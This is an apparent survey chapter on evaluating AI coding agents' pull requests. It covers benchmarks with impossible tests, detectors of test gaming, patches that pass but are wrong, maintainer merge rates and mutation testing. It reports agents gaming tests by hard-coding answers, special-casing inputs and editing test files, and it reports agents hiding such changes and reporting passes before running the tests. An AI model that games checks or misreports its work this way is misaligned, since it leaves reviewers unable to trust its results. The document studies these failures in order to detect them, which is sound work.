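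Researchers can measure gaming more directly by giving agents tests that no correct program can pass. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, is the early example. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes two of its sets, with 103 small programming tasks in each. In the first, one assertion expects a value that contradicts the task's description, as if suite D required a fee of 5 for an ordinary order of 50. In the second, two assertions expect different values for the same input. The agent should report the faulty test, and any pass means it broke the specification or interfered with the tests.

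According to Gomez, leading models in the original study exploited the tests up to 76% of the time. Newer results vary a great deal.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | small functions, one wrong expected value | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% |
| | | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3% |
| Ghosh | small functions, two contradictory assertions | all three | 0% |
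| Liang and colleagues | real code bases, tests that conflict with the specification | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 28–30% |
| | | Claude Fable 5 | 18% |

The agents also gamed the tests in different ways. In Ghosh's experiment, they always special-cased their code, which can satisfy one wrong assertion but not two contradictory ones. On the real code bases, the most common method was editing the tests. The two studies used different models and kinds of task, so it's unclear which explains the difference.

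The rate also depends heavily on what the agent has been told. On 60 of Ghosh's tasks, Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 with the ordinary instructions, but only one when the instructions ended with "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." When Liang and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 its own notes from ten legitimate repairs of outdated tests, its rate rose from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will game tests under another team's instructions. A team can learn more by giving its own agent a few tasks with a deliberately contradictory test.

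Accidental faults in tests can also lead to gaming. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained wrong data. The models gamed the tests in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%), 50 by hard-coding answers and 35 by editing test files. On problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero. The 23.6% overstates how often models in general game faulty tests, because Gomez left out six models that had rarely gamed the tests in a trial. Gomez also counted every edit to a test file as gaming, even if the agent's solution was correct and the test was wrong.

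Even when a task's tests contradict its description, a pass doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The description may be out of date, so an agent may reasonably follow the test. What matters then is whether it tells the user about the conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that agents clearly explained it in only 72 of 264 gamed runs (27%).

Ghosh found that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention the special case while working in any of their 52 gamed runs. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the agent named the special case in all 55 gamed runs, including three by Haiku 5.5. A reviewer can easily ask for the same report, though an agent acting deceptively might answer differently.

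### Automated detectors and their error rates

Automated detectors look for particular kinds of gaming. Yao and colleagues have an agent check for hard-coded expected values, special cases for tested inputs, code that detects when it is under test, tampering with the test runner, and stubs in parts of the program that the tests don't reach. When the agent flags a possible fault, it must write a new test that fails on the submitted program and passes on a reference solution. A second agent then checks that the request requires the behaviour being tested. A person can rerun the new test, but most pull requests don't come with a reference solution. A failing test also shows only that the program is wrong, so somebody still has to decide whether the coding agent gamed the tests.

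*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) classifies a model's behaviour during training on programming tasks. The categories include ways of finding the answer and altering the check.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| tampering with the test runner or its set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
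| fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| writing code with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| all runs | | 60.0% |

The only behaviours with an above-average pass rate were retrieving a solution and looking up a fix. A copied fix can look the same in the final code as one the agent wrote itself, so a detector needs the agent's command and network logs to catch it. Runs that involved tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to the protections it had added, but agents may also resort to tampering when they can't solve a task. An automated review labelled these behaviours, and some of them may be harmless, since programmers often search a project's history to find out why a line is there.

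When the Qwen Team penalised suspicious behaviour during training, the share of runs that passed and triggered its monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The monitor's rules defined what counted as suspicious, so neither figure includes any gaming that the monitor missed.

Ghosh measures detectors' errors better, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by gaming it. The table compares detectors on the 55 gamed runs and 202 passes on ordinary tasks. The judge was the language model Sonnet 5.5.

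| Detector | Gamed runs caught | Ordinary passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| judge with the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| judge with only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| fixed rules for file changes, network use and test values in the code | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

Some of the judge's flags on ordinary passes were justified. In three of those runs, the task's test contradicted the task's description, and the agent had changed its code to fit the test.

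A judge will probably do worse on real pull requests. The gamed runs all involved plain special cases in short programs, and the judge came from the same model family as the agents. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark of 517 recorded runs covering 54 categories of gaming, on which GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of only 63%.

Judging individual steps is harder still. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used the model GLM-5 to mark sentence-length passages in which an agent was gaming a test. Compared with human labels, GLM-5 had an F1 score of 0.784. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. In some of the passages GLM-5 marked, the agent only considered a shortcut, and sometimes rejected it.

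Even a low rate of false alarms matters when gaming is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pull requests are gamed, and a judge flags all of them but also flags 2.5% of the rest, about the rate in Ghosh's experiment. That adds about 24 false alarms, so more than half of the warnings are wrong. After a warning, a reviewer should therefore alter the inputs or read the code before concluding that the agent gamed the tests.

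The judge also depends on the record it reads. In a demonstration with scripted agents, Ghosh showed that changing a log could hide an agent's actions from a simple keyword-based judge, while a copy stored out of the agent's reach still showed them. In a trial of 40 runs, Sonnet 5.5 never altered its log. In five runs, though, before running the tests, it wrote a report saying they had passed. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before finishing, so only the record of its commands showed that it had first reported a pass without evidence.

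## How often code that passes automated checks is wrong or unacceptable

An agent can pass every test without gaming any of them and still deliver code that nobody should merge. Suppose a customer reports that a bulky order of 60 wrongly ships free, and the project tests the fix with only that order. One agent's fix charges for delivery of bulky orders only up to 100, so it passes the test but is functionally wrong for larger orders. Another agent gets the rule right but rewrites half of the checkout code, and the maintainers (the people who decide what goes into the project) reject it. A third agent's fix is correct and gets merged, but it copies the free-delivery limit of 50 into four files, so anyone who changes the limit later has to find all four. Researchers have measured these problems separately, and the rate of one is a poor guide to the rates of the others.

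### Passing code that is functionally wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading:

1. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.
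3. It also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the original fix.
4. The patch counts as a solution only if all of these tests pass.

The tests come from the project itself. Developers wrote the second-step tests to check their own fix, so they had no reason to anticipate the mistakes someone else's fix might contain.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu retested passing patches from three tools, running all of the developers' tests instead of only the benchmark's selection. They estimated from the failures that 7.8% of the patches were incorrect. This method needs no new tests, but it can't find mistakes that the existing tests don't cover.

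In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests to look for such mistakes. Their method has two stages. In the first, a language model writes tests from the issue, the original fix and the original tests. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of that fix, such as the wording of an error message. A program finds the lines in the surrounding function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any the tests don't yet cover.

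The second stage resembles mutation testing. A model writes faulty variants of the original fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the original fix. If a variant behaves differently but passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a variant behaves the same but fails a new test, the model loosens that test.

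The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. Each agent had attempted 500 tasks, making 15,000 attempts in total, so the rejections lowered the average score by 14.6 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

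In one task, from the web framework Django, the fix had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert the password passed. They would fail if the password were a number. One weak test can miss the same mistake in many agents' patches, so the 2,184 rejections, which come from 251 of the 500 tasks, aren't independent evidence.

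Some rejections may be wrong. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected tests that were too strict in 53 of them. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches. The researchers also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, such as a patch that handles the main case but omits an exception.

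UTBoost, an older tool for strengthening the same benchmark, rejected only 105 (1%) of the same 11,041 patches, so the difference in rejections comes entirely from the tests. In SWE-ABS, tests aimed at uncovered lines increased the average drop in scores by about 1 point, and tests aimed at faulty variants increased it by another 3.3 points. This fits the earlier evidence that coverage is a poor guide to how well tests check the code they run.

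### Security fixes that only stop the crash

Security bug reports often include a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the bug. A common way to grade a fix is to rerun the proof of concept and see whether the program still crashes. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this check with a stricter one, based on the tests that maintainers had added with their own fix for each bug. They used 112 real bugs from 84 C/C++, Go and Rust projects.

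The researchers built each patched program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran the maintainers' added tests.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' added tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
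| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests did little to identify those 33, because nearly every patch passed them.

A bug in PHP's `range` function shows how a patch can pass a project's existing tests but fail the maintainers' new test. The function crashed when given a number and an empty list. The maintainers corrected the condition that wrongly treated these inputs as text. A more defensive patch raises an error at the point of the crash unless both inputs are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call that the new test includes.

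The figure of about a third is the share of patches that behaved differently from what the maintainers wanted. It includes genuine faults and possibly some acceptable alternatives, because the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, can also enforce design choices that the bug report never mentioned.

The share may also depend on what the agent is given. For the 62 Go bugs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 43 cases without the proof of concept, and 26 of those patches passed the maintainers' tests. With the proof of concept, it stopped the crash in 59 cases, and 30 passed. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainers' tests therefore rose from about 40% to 49%, though with so few bugs that increase could be chance.

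Newer models still make this mistake. *PatchBench* (2026) examined 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed on related attacks or harmless inputs. The most common reason, found in 41 of them, was that the patch blocked only the path described in the crash report. Agents also silenced some crashes by deleting the operation that caused them, or the whole feature.

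### Passing code that maintainers would reject

A maintainer's decision to merge code is in some ways a weaker standard than correctness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant speed-up or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. For 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they would have failed the revert check.

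Maintainers also reject code that works. In the most direct study of this, from March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, covering 95 tasks, and either approved each one or requested changes. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected good patches.

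The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, mixed in with the agents' work, and approved only 68% of them, though the projects had merged them all years before. METR treats this rate as the ceiling and divides every approval rate by it. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge 34%, the adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%, and the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 26 points to 10.

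Across five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have merged roughly 37% of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. The 37% is an estimate from the published figures. The agents passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 55.8%, and subtracting the unadjusted gap leaves 20.9% of attempts that maintainers would have merged.

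The adjustment is reasonable but inexact, because it treats rejections of human patches as noise, and some of those patches may have been rejected because the project's standards had changed since the original merge. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many rejections were over small details. METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way there. The agents' scores under this threshold were still about half of their test scores.

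Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The patch didn't resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor. For example, it was too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

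These agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result doesn't show how often maintainers would reject current agents' work. Each agent also had a single attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, while the human patches had usually been reviewed and revised before their original merge. METR says better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems and doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

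Other features of the study favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. The tasks were also small, and the average human patch changed about 17 lines. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used much larger tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, and none of the pull requests METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge.

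It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

### Newer evidence on mergeable code

No published study appears to have repeated METR's experiment with late-2026 agents. The closest is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and list the requirements a pull request must meet to avoid being refused. These cover correctness and may also cover performance or changes to unrelated files. A solution that fails any of them scores 0. Other solutions get a score for how many of the remaining criteria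 they meet, such as readability.

The best model at the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The scores don't separate code that didn't work from code that worked but broke another rule, so they can't be used to calculate a gap like METR's. Cognition sells a product in this market and doesn't publish the tasks.

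In one of the tasks, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The printed text is the same either way, so no test of current behaviour could detect the problem. But if somebody later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there, and the maintainer would block the merge for this reason.

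Senior SWE-bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a "tasteful" solve rate, which counts only code that works and meets a senior engineer's standards. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.1% in July (Snorkel AI, 2026). On Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*, Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. The newer agents are evidently much better than Opus 4.7, but still far from reliable. The comparison isn't exact, because Snorkel AI removed five tasks after finding that agents had copied fixes from newer releases of the same software.

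Maintainers usually know when an agent wrote a pull request, and that affects their decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written it and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. A project's merge rate for agents' work therefore reflects reviewers' trust as well as the code, a problem that METR's blind reviews avoid.

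### Passing code that makes later work harder

A reviewer sees one change at a time, but poor structure may cause trouble only several changes later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program and then extend it repeatedly, across 36 problems with 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its own code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to organise it. Hidden tests then check the program's behaviour.

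In one problem, the agent writes a code-search tool for Python files and later has to add support for JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of that code.

The researchers measure structure with two numbers. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They start with cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly 1 plus the number of conditions in a function, and combine it with the number of lines:

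mass = CC × √lines

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. `delivery_fee` has two conditions and four lines, so its CC is 3 and its mass is 3 × √4, or 6. Suppose the only other function in the shop's program, which handles the checkout, has a CC of 12 and 36 lines. Its mass is 12 × √36, or 72, so erosion is 72/78, or 92%. Splitting the checkout function into several functions with a CC of 5 or less would lower erosion to 0.

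The second number, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a handwritten loop that finds the largest value when Python has a function for it.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added a nearly identical block of code for each new option. For comparison, the researchers sampled the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub and found that erosion rose in 53% of them. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the GitHub projects.

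Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models. In the first column of percentages, a stage counts only if the program passes every test so far, including those from earlier stages. In the second, the program has to pass only the current stage's tests, and in the third, only the tests for behaviour that the stage's specification explicitly mentions.

| Agent and effort setting | All tests so far | Current stage's tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
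|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 473 GitHub projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

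GPT-5.5 had the best result in the original paper, 14.8%, so GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% means it passed three more of the 196 stages. The strict count is harsh because one mistake in an early stage makes every later stage fail until the agent fixes it. Verbosity has improved more. GPT-6 Astra's figure is below the average for the GitHub projects, if Snorkel AI still measures it as the paper did.

It is less certain that high erosion makes later work harder. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from start to finish, and the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, but the later stages may simply be more difficult. The paper's experiment with prompts is better evidence, and it counts against the claim. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the GitHub average. The agent should then have passed more stages if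 erosion were the main cause of failures, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its score on the current stage's tests fell from 28.1% to 24.0%.

SlopCodeBench is good evidence that agents' code loses structure as it grows, but weak evidence about how much that matters. The prompt may have harmed the agent's work in other ways, and the problems have only three to eight stages, which may be too few for tidier code to help. Nobody in the experiment had to read the code, so the study doesn't measure how hard it would be for a person to maintain.

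### Tests that reject correct code

Automated checks also reject some correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

In 49 tasks, only a particular implementation could pass the tests. In one of these, from the code checker pylint, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would crash the tests. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original pull request had fixed three separate problems in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests covered all three, but the task description mentioned only one.

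*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's second audit, which covers SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken. Unlike the first audit, this one also counted tests that were too weak. The table's counts for SWE-bench Pro come from rounded percentages.

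| Audit | Broken tasks | Mainly tests too weak, so wrong code can pass | Other faults, mostly ones that make correct code fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 often-failed tasks | 82 | not counted | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, AI agents' review | 200 | about 30 | about 170 |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review | 249 | about 69 | about 180 |

The last column includes vague or misleading descriptions as well as overly strict tests, because an agent that follows such a description is not to blame for failing. It also includes seven SWE-bench Verified tasks with miscellaneous faults.

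The table doesn't establish that strict tests are a far bigger problem than weak ones. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, and such tasks are likely to include those with unfair tests. Tasks with weak tests would rarely have been in the sample, because tests that let wrong code through make a task look easy. Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for weak tests and found them in about half of SWE-bench Verified, and at a similar rate in a sample of SWE-bench Pro. But they counted a task if their new tests rejected even one patch that had passed the original tests, while OpenAI counted it only if reviewers considered weak tests its main problem.

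METR's 31 failing patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, because METR's tasks weren't selected for difficulty.

Models sometimes pass tasks even when the tests are unfair. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests can explain about 30 of these passes. For the others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized the original fix during training. OpenAI found evidence of such memorization on SWE-bench Verified. The tests for one Django task required an option, `edit_only`, that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the Django release that introduced it.

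The software that runs the tests can also fail a correct patch. Le and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and updated an existing test to match. The agent's changes to the test file clashed with the evaluation's own edits, so the patch counted as a failure. In a full run on the 112 bugs, such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases. The researchers now restore the original test files before applying the evaluation's edits. They also traced a series of long delays to Claude Code, which was calling a second model before every command. Their set-up couldn't reach that model, so each call hung for two minutes, and slow projects ran out of time.

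Stricter tests tend to accept less wrong code but reject more correct code, as in the 53 overly strict tasks in SWE-ABS. Lu and colleagues try to avoid this by having a language model adapt the tests to each solution, for instance by changing the name of the function the tests call. This should keep correct code from failing because of a name, but the model can make mistakes when it adapts the tests.

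### Why there is no single miss rate

It is tempting to combine these results into one figure for how often passing code is bad. The table shows why that doesn't work.

| Study | Code that passed | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Python fixes by 30 agents, up to December 2025 | rejection by strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Le and colleagues | security fixes by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped a crash | failing the maintainers' added tests | 32.7% |
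| *Merged, Not Measured* | agents' merged fixes for slow code | no significant speed-up, or a slowdown | 9 of 30 |
| METR | Python fixes by five models, mid-2024 to late 2025 | a maintainer requesting changes | about 63% (32% for human patches) |

The figures can't be added together because the same patch may fail in several ways. For example, a maintainer who rejects a patch for not resolving the issue may have found the same fault that a strengthened test would catch. The figures also cover patches that passed different checks. Stopping one crash is a much weaker requirement than passing a project's tests, and passing tests the agent wrote may be weaker still, because those tests tend to miss so much.

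Even with the same tests and the same definition of failure, the share of passing patches that are wrong depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and one in five incorrect ones. An agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right will have 84 passing patches, of which 4 (5%) are wrong. An agent that gets 40 right will have 52 passing patches, of which 12 (23%) are wrong. A share measured on last year's agents may therefore be too high for this year's, even if the tests haven't changed.

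The share of faulty patches that pass a simple check, such as whether the crash stops, can also rise as models improve. In Le and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.0 produced 63 patches that failed the maintainers' tests, and 38 of those (60%) had stopped the crash. Opus 4.7, the better model, produced 44 patches that failed those tests, and 33 of them (75%) had stopped the crash.

To find its own agent's miss rate, a team has to closely examine a random sample of passing pull requests. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 10 of 50 are wrong, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

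## Arranging the checks for an agent's pull request

Every check described so far misses some faults, but running all of them on every change would be slow. It makes sense to start with checks that take seconds and finish with those that take a person's time. Some checks also depend on others. For example, a mutant in a line that no test runs always survives, so coverage should come before mutation testing.

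### A working order

| Check | When to run it | What stops the merge | What to do about a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Static rules | the change adds or edits tests | a new test has no assertion that can fail, or an old test loses its last one | record why the test needs no assertion, or add its helper to the checker's list |
| 2. Edits to tests and settings, and a clean run of the original tests | every change | the request doesn't explain an edit, or the failure of an original test | quote the sentence that explains it, and approve the edit |
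| 3. Revert check | the change alters behaviour | no new test fails an assertion on the old code | for a refactoring, check that the tests pass on both versions; for a new function, use stubs |
| 4. Diff coverage | the change adds or alters program lines | no test runs a line that implements part of the request | accept the gap with a written reason, such as code for another operating system |
| 5. Mutation of the changed lines | tests run those lines | a surviving mutant breaks a rule in the request | mark the mutant as not useful, and stop the tool from making others like it |
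| 6. Held-out or independently written tests | the change adds a feature, or a mistake would be costly | a test fails and the request supports its expected value | correct or drop the test, and clarify the request if it was vague |
| 7. Human review of expected values and design | every change | an expected value contradicts the request, or the maintainers wouldn't accept the design | settle the disagreement, and add the missing rule to the request or the project's guidelines |

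None of these conditions is a minimum percentage, because an agent can reach a percentage without testing anything important. If the agent changes its work in response to a check, the earlier checks have to run again, because it could, for example, respond to a surviving mutant by adding a hollow test.

The later checks are meant to catch faults like the one in `total > 50`. Suppose `delivery_fee` used to ignore `bulky`, and the project's only tests are suite C. An agent adds the bulky rule, accidentally changes `>=` to `>`, and submits the earlier test, with its five expected results copied from the faulty function. That test has full coverage and kills all seven kinds of mutant. It also fails on the old code, and suite C still passes, so the pull request gets through the first five checks. Only an independent test of an order totalling exactly 50, or a person who compares the test's expected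 fee with the rule, will stop it.

### The cost of mutating the changed lines

Suppose a tool makes 40 mutants of the changed lines and the project's tests take 30 seconds. Running the whole suite on each mutant takes 40 × 30 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. If the tool runs only the tests that reach each mutated line, and these take 3 seconds per mutant, the total is 40 × 3 = 120 seconds, or 2 minutes.

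Reading the surviving mutants may then take longer than producing them. If 5 of the 40 survive and a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each, that adds 25 minutes. A team that wants to use mutation testing on every pull request therefore has to show reviewers fewer mutants.

### Mutation testing during code review at Google

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google uses mutation testing in code review. When a developer sends a change for review, the system measures coverage and creates at most one mutant for each changed line that tests run. It skips lines that rarely deserve a test, such as those that write debug messages. It shows some of the surviving mutants as comments beside the code. A reviewer can click "Please fix", which requires the author to deal with the mutant, and either person can click "Not useful".

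In a sample of 5,000 changes, making every possible mutant would have produced a median of 820 per change. Allowing one per line reduced this to 77, and skipping the uninteresting lines reduced it to 7. Early on, developers considered only 15% of the reported mutants worth acting on. Over six years, their complaints were turned into rules, and the share rose to 89%. But developers rated only about 3% of the mutants they saw, so the 89% may not hold for the rest.

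In a second paper, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied the long-term effects. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they changed along with it, and the fewer mutants survived in later changes. Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage reports. Projects chose whether to take part, so the teams that used mutation testing may already have cared more about tests.

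The researchers also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had already fixed. For 70% of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have reported a surviving mutant that the fix's new tests later killed. These bugs were all in code that tests already ran, so line coverage would not have flagged them.

A developer would still have had to act on the mutant. In *Please fix this mutant* (2023), by Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, developers resolved 38% of the mutants they saw, and 60% of those that a reviewer had marked "Please fix". They left the others because they doubted that a test was worthwhile, planned to write it in a later change, or already had a test in another suite that caught the fault. Blocking every change with a surviving mutant would have held up many changes for no good reason.

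Google's figures describe people's work and predate today's coding agents. An agent can write a test for every mutant within minutes, so response time matters less and whether the tests are worth keeping matters more.

### Tests for chosen faults at Meta

According to Meta (2025), engineers using its Automated Compliance Hardening tool (ACH) start by describing in plain text a particular kind of fault that worries them, and the description can be incomplete. A language model creates mutants that contain this kind of fault and that no existing test catches, then writes tests to kill them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this avoids the problem of equivalent mutants, because a mutant that a test has killed can't be equivalent to the original.

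*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a tool called ACH that targeted privacy faults in 10,795 classes of Android code. ACH made 9,095 mutants and produced 571 tests. Engineers from Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Evidently, many of the tests were useful but had little to do with privacy.

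ACH keeps tests that pass on the current code, so they can detect later mistakes but not ones already there. Meta has since added "catching" tests, which pass on the old code and fail on the new code, the opposite of the revert check. Such a test can't be merged with the change. Either the engineer meant to change the behaviour and the test is useless, or the test has found a bug.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe the method:

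1. A language model infers what the change is for from the code, title and summary.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong, and makes a mutant of the old code for each.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on a mutant.
4. The system runs these tests on the new code and keeps any that fail.

This produced at least one candidate for 7.9% of the changes it was tried on, compared with 1.6% for ACH's ordinary tests. Most candidates were false alarms. Fixed rules and three language models filtered them, and the models' scores reduced the amount people had to check by about 70%. Meta's team then contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

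The other 33 messages took the engineers a few minutes at most to answer, because they didn't have to read any test code and only had to say whether a change in behaviour was intended. For the faulty pull request above, the message might be "An order of exactly 50 used to ship free and now costs 5. Is that intended?" That question should go to a person who knows the shop's rule, since the agent that misread the rule might say yes. The method works only where the old behaviour was right, so it can't check a feature that didn't exist before.

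### AI reviewers

Many teams also have a second model review each pull request, partly because people can't keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on these pull requests and to 46% on the others.

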